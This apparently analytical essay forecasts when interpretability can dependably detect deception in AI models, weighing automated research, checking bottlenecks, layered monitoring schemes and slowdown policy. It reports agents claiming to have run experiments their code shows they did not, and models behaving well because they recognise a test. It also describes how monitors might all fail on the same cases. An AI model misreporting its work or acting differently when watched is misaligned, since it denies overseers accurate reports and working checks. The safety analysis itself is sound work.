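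Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, which optimists can also cite. But the largest underestimates were for tasks whose answers are quick to check, and detecting deception isn't one of them. Faster AI progress also means people will need interpretability sooner, so it helps the field only if AI can do much of the interpretability research.

### Can AI agents do the research?

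AI agents can already do a good deal of interpretability work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating a process that people designed and automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. For example, agents that describe every neuron in a model are following a process that people designed, but an agent would be doing research if it worked out that neurons were the wrong thing to describe.

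*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a task somewhere between the two. Each agent had to search the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese. It could write its own test passages, perhaps some in Portuguese and some in English about Portuguese, and see which features they activated. The best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 for being active on the right texts and not on others, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts.

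The agents did much worse when the researchers used the chosen features to make the model write about the concept. The agents' best score was 31, compared with 58 for the experts' features. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because they could see only which features were active and couldn't test how those features changed the model's writing before submitting an answer. Stronger models have also come out since. But the agents often misread their own measurements, which is a more serious weakness in a researcher.

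It can be hard to tell whether an agent has done well. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of their six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. It proposed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and used its tools about 14 times per component. Its explanations matched the published ones often enough to look competitive with human experts.

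Then the researchers looked more closely. The model seemed to remember at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess the answer to others from superficial clues. Some of the published explanations were themselves doubtful, like the one for the previous-token head, so an agent that disagreed with them might have been right. A simpler system, which read a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well as the agent. (*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* does report that agents improved on one-go explanations by testing rival hypotheses.)

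The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a cruder problem, in which agents claimed to have tested the effect of removing part of a model but their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance the field unless people also automate some of the checking, and that nobody yet has the tools to check the agents that would do that checking.

Mathematics has less of this problem because a computer can check a formal proof. In interpretability, a wrong explanation can look just like a right one. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for experiments and four for checking the conclusion. If agents do the experiments a hundred times as fast and people still do the checking, the project takes just over four weeks, which is only about two and a half times as fast. If agents could also do the checking a hundred times as fast, the project would take less than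 a day.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is more hopeful about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. The previous-token head example partly supports him, since 150 passages were enough to cast doubt on a published claim. But it is easier to discover that a label is wrong than to find the right one or to tell whether an explanation of a whole model has left something out.

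*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a way for computers to check interpretability tools. One AI would invent the tools and be rewarded when they helped a second AI do unfamiliar tasks better or with less computation. In one of these tasks, the second AI predicts which of several training examples would improve a model most. A computer can find the right answer by trying them all, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

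This might work well for questions of that type. But the proposal gives long-term scheming as an example of something its tools might fail to detect, because the training tasks would be much shorter than the schemes. Developers also couldn't simply use another AI to judge whether a model was scheming, because the tools would learn to exploit the judge's biases. AI labour will probably speed up interpretability a great deal where someone can check the result, but much less in the cases that matter most for safety.

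### Learning by failing

Researchers normally find out how hard a problem is by failing to solve it. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes the usual cycle, in which optimistic young scientists ignore the warnings of cynical veterans, find that their own theories are wrong, and become cynical veterans themselves. Sometimes a field is too new to have veterans. Yudkowsky's example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which predicted that a carefully selected group could in one summer make a significant advance on problems such as language. Papert made a summer plan of his own ten years later.

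Yudkowsky doesn't think this cycle can be relied on for alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people want), because if a very powerful AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. In *AGI Ruin* he calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try". He thinks people would solve alignment in a hundred years if they could retry as often as they liked. Since they can't, he wants researchers to adopt a veteran's pessimism now, before they learn it from failure.

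The reasoning behind this advice is sound, because anyone who knows they will be more pessimistic next year already has a reason to be more pessimistic today. But it applies only if they know which way they will change their mind. A forecaster who followed it in 2021 would have taken an estimate that was already much too low, for AI's scores in mathematics, and lowered it further.

Christiano agrees that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot by experimenting on weaker systems, and he mentions that interpretability already has standards that researchers can't meet. He sees the trouble as that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.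 He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he and Christiano disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in very capable AI, such as a model changing its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. Some models already show a mild form of this when they behave well because they recognise a test. Researchers have therefore been able to study the problem before any catastrophe, which supports Christiano. But Yudkowsky reasoned that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of all the problems will appear after it.

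Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about interpretability in particular, though he also finds many of its supporters too optimistic. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged Christiano's predictions somewhat better than Yudkowsky's overall, but recalled that Christiano had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad because AI improved faster than he expected.

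Interpretability has already had plenty of harmless failures. The researchers who had hoped for most from sparse autoencoders were disappointed and changed their plans, so the field now has what Yudkowsky would call veterans. But researchers noticed these failures because they could compare the results with something else, such as an ordinary probe that did better. If a tool misses real deception, they may never find out, because a clean scan of a deceptive model looks the same as a clean scan of an honest one. They can therefore learn from such a failure only if they planted the fault themselves or discovered it in some other way.

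### Solved but not understood

The networks that finally succeeded at vision and translation use methods that nobody fully understands. This matters little for uses such as photo search, but it is a problem for interpretability, which aims to understand how networks work.

The same kind of solution in interpretability would be a trained system that reads a model's internal activity and reports that the model is lying, without anyone knowing how the system can tell. Natural language autoencoders are a step in this direction. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives a 25% chance that automated research will lead to a collection of tools that work on particular tasks but give people no systematic insight. It gives a 5% chance to a complete translation of a model into terms that people understand. Its most likely outcome, at 35%, is an account that reproduces much of a model's performance but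 leaves a significant part unexplained.

A tool that nobody understands could still give good leads, because an engineer can confirm them independently. It could also be a good detector, but only of things that people can label, because they would need labels to measure its errors.

Using such a tool in a safety argument is harder still. Developers who don't trust a model because they can't see how it works would have to trust a second network whose workings they can't see either. They might have better grounds for trusting the second one if it were much smaller, or if they had trained it separately and gave it no power to act.

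The tool's workings would matter least at the most demanding level of reliance. If an AI produced a formal proof that a model would never do some specified thing, a simple program could check the proof, and nobody would need to know how the AI had found it. But no one can yet produce such a proof for a large model, or even state exactly what it should rule out.

Unless an explanation can be proved correct, people need a way to judge it that doesn't depend on understanding its source. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests asking whether the explanation helps an expert notice when something is wrong. Its example is a family doctor who uses an AI system and knows medicine but not neural networks. Researchers could give doctors cases in which the AI had made known mistakes, and count how many mistakes they caught with and without the explanations. The test requires somebody to know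 the right answer, which is usually easier to establish for a patient's illness than for a model's intentions.

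## What timeline follows, and how should safety plans allow for error?

People can't use this history to predict a single date for dependable interpretability, because its different uses will probably become dependable years or decades apart. The history can still help them choose plans that won't fail if their dates are wrong.

### Multiplying by past overruns

In April 2025, Amodei bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. One way to correct his forecast for optimism would be to work out how many times longer than forecast an earlier project took, and multiply his figure by that number. Dostert's forecast shows why this fails. He expected useful machine translation in three to five years, and how wrong he was depends on what counts as useful:

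| What counts as success | Years it took from 1954 | Multiplier | Amodei's MRI would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough English that specialists can use | 10 | 2 to 3.3 | 2035 to 2058 |
| Good output in one narrow field | About 23 | 4.6 to 7.7 | 2048 to 2102 |
| As good as a qualified translator on ordinary text | About 65 | 13 to 22 | 2090 to 2242 |

A range from 2035 to 2242 is too wide to plan with, and other cases make it wider. Papert allowed about two months to get as far as recognizing cups, but it took 46 years, about 280 times as long. At that rate, the MRI would take at least 1,400 years. In 2016, researchers expected AI to need 50 years to prove theorems fit for a top journal, but it needed at most ten, a fifth of the estimate. At that rate, the MRI would be due between April 2026 and April 2027.

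Multiplying also assumes that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. Dostert's five-year forecast was 30 times as long as Papert's two-month one, yet their errors were similar, at about 60 years and 46 years. Papert's multiplier is very large mainly because his forecast was so short.

### What faster research would change

Past overruns also happened when people did all the research, and AI agents now do some of it. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter.

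Suppose that dependable interpretability needs 20 more years of work at today's pace. If the true figure is ten times as large, the work will take 200 years at constant speed. Now suppose instead that research speed doubles every year. After *t* years the speed is 2ᵗ times today's, and adding up the work done along the way gives:

work done = (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

The first year produces about 1.4 years' worth of work at today's pace, the second 2.9, the third 5.8 and the fourth 11.5. At this rate, 20 years' worth of work takes 3.9 years and 200 years' worth takes 7.1. A tenfold underestimate of the work, which would add 180 years at today's pace, therefore adds a little over three.

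This looks like very good news for interpretability, but faster research also speeds up the AI systems that people want to inspect. Suppose a dangerous capability needs ten years' work at today's pace, and its research accelerates in the same way:

| | At constant speed | If speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| Interpretability, if the estimate is right | 20 years | 3.9 years |
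| Interpretability, if the estimate is ten times too low | 200 years | 7.1 years |

The capability arrives first in both columns. If both kinds of research speed up equally, the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. For interpretability to arrive first, its research would have to go more than twice as fast as the capability research throughout, or more than 20 times as fast if the estimate is ten times too low.

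The doubling is only an assumption. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. That makes a doubling plausible for one company in one year, but it is weak evidence about interpretability or later years.

### The work that may not speed up

Checking is the part of interpretability research most likely to stay slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the output of AI systems has grown much faster than the time human experts have to review it. The paper suggests that specialised AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but only after people have done the additional checking needed to test those systems for safety and trustworthiness.

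Some checks also take a fixed amount of time. A company has to wait a year to learn whether a detector's error rate holds for a year of real use. Researchers who need examples of deception that nobody planted have to wait for them to occur, and then for investigators to agree on what happened. If a new model replaces the old one before they finish, they may have to start again.

Suppose that two of the 20 years of work are checks of this kind, which begin when the rest is done. The other 18 years of work take 3.8 years under yearly doubling, so the total is 5.8 years instead of 3.9. If both parts are ten times as large as expected, the total is 27 years, because the accelerated work still takes only about 7 years but the checks, which don't speed up, take 20.

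New ideas could be another bottleneck. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether making very powerful AI safe will need 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. Adding AI agents wouldn't speed up that research much, although using agents that think faster would.

### One forecast for each use

The following dates are rough judgements, not results of the model. They assume that AI development continues without a long pause.

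| Use of interpretability | What would count as success | Even odds by | One chance in ten of taking until after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to investigation | It regularly finds causes of serious misbehaviour that equally skilled people miss without it | 2028 | 2032 |
| Detector with a known error rate, for deception | Researchers have measured its errors on deception that nobody planted | 2031 | 2050 |
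| Evidence in a safety argument | Outside evaluators accept a clean result as a main reason to release a leading model | 2035 | 2070 |
| Proof that a problem is absent | A proof covers one precisely defined fault in a whole leading model | No date; about 10% by 2040 | Perhaps never |

The first date is close because interpretability tools already do this in some audits. They don't yet regularly outperform a good engineer who reads transcripts.

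Probes can already detect some labelled content with a measured error rate, so the second forecast is only about deception. The prediction site Manifold has a small play-money market, *AI honesty #3*, on whether interpretability tools for detecting deceptive AI will exist by 2027. At one point traders put the chance at 48%. The market's creator would accept a tool that caught 30% of deceptions with almost no false alarms, and a definition that covered only 40% of what people usually mean by "deceptive". A tool could therefore qualify while catching about 12% of deception in the ordinary sense (0.3 × 0.4). Such a tool would be worth having, but its failure to raise an alarm would be very little evidence that a model wasn't deceptive.

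The third date is at the end of the period Amodei bet on, so it reflects less confidence than his bet. A clean result becomes good evidence only after a lot of slow checking, much of which developers may have to repeat for each new model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

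Proving that a model is safe is the use of interpretability that is hardest to put a date on. Wiblin summarises Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", and researchers still can't fully explain a network with 432 weights. But AI researchers were also far too pessimistic about when AI would prove hard theorems, so putting the chance of a safety proof at zero would repeat their mistake.

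### What should change these forecasts?

Each of the following would be a reason to move a date by several years:

- **Unplanted deception.** By the end of 2028, researchers test a detector on a model its makers have never seen. It catches at least 30% of deceptions that nobody planted, with fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 honest conversations. The second date should then be earlier.
- **A large blind test.** By the end of 2029, outsiders make 300 faulty models by many different methods, and an interpretability tool flags all of them while clearing at least 95% of sound ones. The third date should be earlier. If the tool misses more than 30, it should be later.
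- **Missed incidents.** Developers confirm five real cases of deception by other means, then run their usual tools on the recorded activity. If the tools miss three or more, the second and third dates should be later.
- **Shelf life.** Researchers move a detector to the next generation of models and measure it again. If its miss rate more than doubles in two generations running, the second and third dates should be later.
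- **The small network.** By the end of 2028, somebody explains the 432-weight network to the Alignment Research Center's own standard. Proof then becomes more likely. If AI agents have worked on it for years and it is still unexplained in 2032, proof becomes less likely.
- **Gao's strictest tests.** By the end of 2030, a method passes one of them on a model the size of GPT-1, which would also make proof more likely.

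*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes the two tests behind the last item. In one, researchers replace a model's activity with activity predicted from their written explanations and check whether the model performs as well as before. In the other, they scramble everything their explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so any higher score would be easy to recognise.

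### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda would combine interpretability with other safeguards rather than wait for it to become reliable. He used to believe interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safety, but came to think he had judged behavioural tests too harshly, because interpretability has equally deep flaws. For a superintelligent system, high reliability would mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that today's approaches can offer that.

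In his scheme, probes that take little compute check every conversation, and an alarm triggers a check that takes more, such as having another model read the flagged model's written reasoning. Testers can also edit that reasoning to include the conclusion that the model isn't being tested. Or they can ask many copies of the model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for contradictions in the answers. Interpretability can be useful even if it is no more accurate than these methods, as long as it fails in different cases.

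The main objection is that the safeguards may all fail in the same cases. Five independent safeguards that each miss 20% of cases would together catch 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵), which is above Nanda's 99.9%. But if one case in 20 gets past every safeguard, adding more of the same kind will never raise the share caught above 95%.

Nanda doesn't claim that his scheme would be enough for a system far smarter than people. He sees three options there: not building it, using less powerful AI to find better methods first, or deploying it and hoping. He thinks imperfect safeguards could still prevent a lot of harm with the AI of the next few years, which should be easier to control.

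### Buying time

In 2025, Amodei described one of his two proposals for giving interpretability more time. He hoped to use part of a lead over China, secured by export controls on chips, because he thought a slowdown would be essentially impossible if both sides reached powerful AI at the same time. This plan works only if the lead is longer than the delay that safety needs.

By September 2026, Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He compares looking for the dangers of advanced AI in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

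Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

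Critics mostly object that these delays are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates their effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
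| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay has an effect of only two or three days because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He supports waiting periods but believes "many years of slowdown" are necessary to make the risk very small.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 12 weeks.

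With the made-up numbers from earlier, an extra year or two could be enough or far too little, depending on how much work interpretability needs. Suppose developers stop improving AI just before the dangerous capability arrives, at year 3.0. Research then stays at about eight times today's speed. If interpretability needed 20 years of work at today's speed, the remaining ten would take about 15 months. If it needed 200, there would be 190 left, which would take 24 years. Amodei's extra year or two would be about right in the first case, but even Lifland's "many years" might not be enough in the second.

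People also disagree about who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. The November proposals would partly address this concern by letting the government block releases and training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

### Investing more in full understanding

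Anyone worried that interpretability will be late could spend more on it now. Gao wants more work on the ambitious programme because the payoff would be large and studying an interpretable GPT-1 could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Private investment may also increase, since The Information has reported OpenAI's interest in Goodfire.

The main objection is that the goal may be unreachable, however much is spent on it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say the programme's main disadvantage is that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes intractable. They also describe attempts to design networks that are easier to interpret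 from the start. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports some progress with such networks but no sign that they will become cheap enough for leading models.

Self-repair is a further problem in existing models. When researchers switch off one component to see what it does, others may compensate for part of the loss, making that component look less important than it is. More money would pay for more experiments, but each one could mislead in the same way.

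Extra funding also saves less time when research is accelerating. In the illustrative model, doubling the speed of interpretability research from the start saves about a year, whether 20 years' work remains (which then takes 3.0 years instead of 3.9) or 200 years' work (6.1 instead of 7.1). A year could matter a lot if the race is close. But doubling a budget rarely doubles the speed of research, especially when the steps have to be done in sequence.

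### Plans that don't wait for interpretability

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan doesn't require anyone to guess when interpretability will be ready.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people would miss out on great benefits while they waited. Lifland accepts that negotiations might fail, so he has a second plan.

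Lifland wants to prevent the development of the most dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Some of the evidence for that confidence might have to come from looking inside models. Such a pause would remove the deadline for interpretability, but people would still need it unless researchers found another way to tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

### Results instead of dates

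Developers could make each step depend on a result rather than a date. For example, they could agree not to give a model control of important systems until a detector had passed a blind test on that model. They could then hand over control as early as 2028 or as late as 2050, depending on when interpretability was ready, without keeping to a timetable based on an old forecast. Amodei favours a similar rule, which would block more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match.

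Such a rule works only if someone can judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes about this, and he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check whether companies comply with a cap without understanding the models. But someone would still have to choose its level, and if interpretability arrived early, the cap would keep slowing research until someone raised it.
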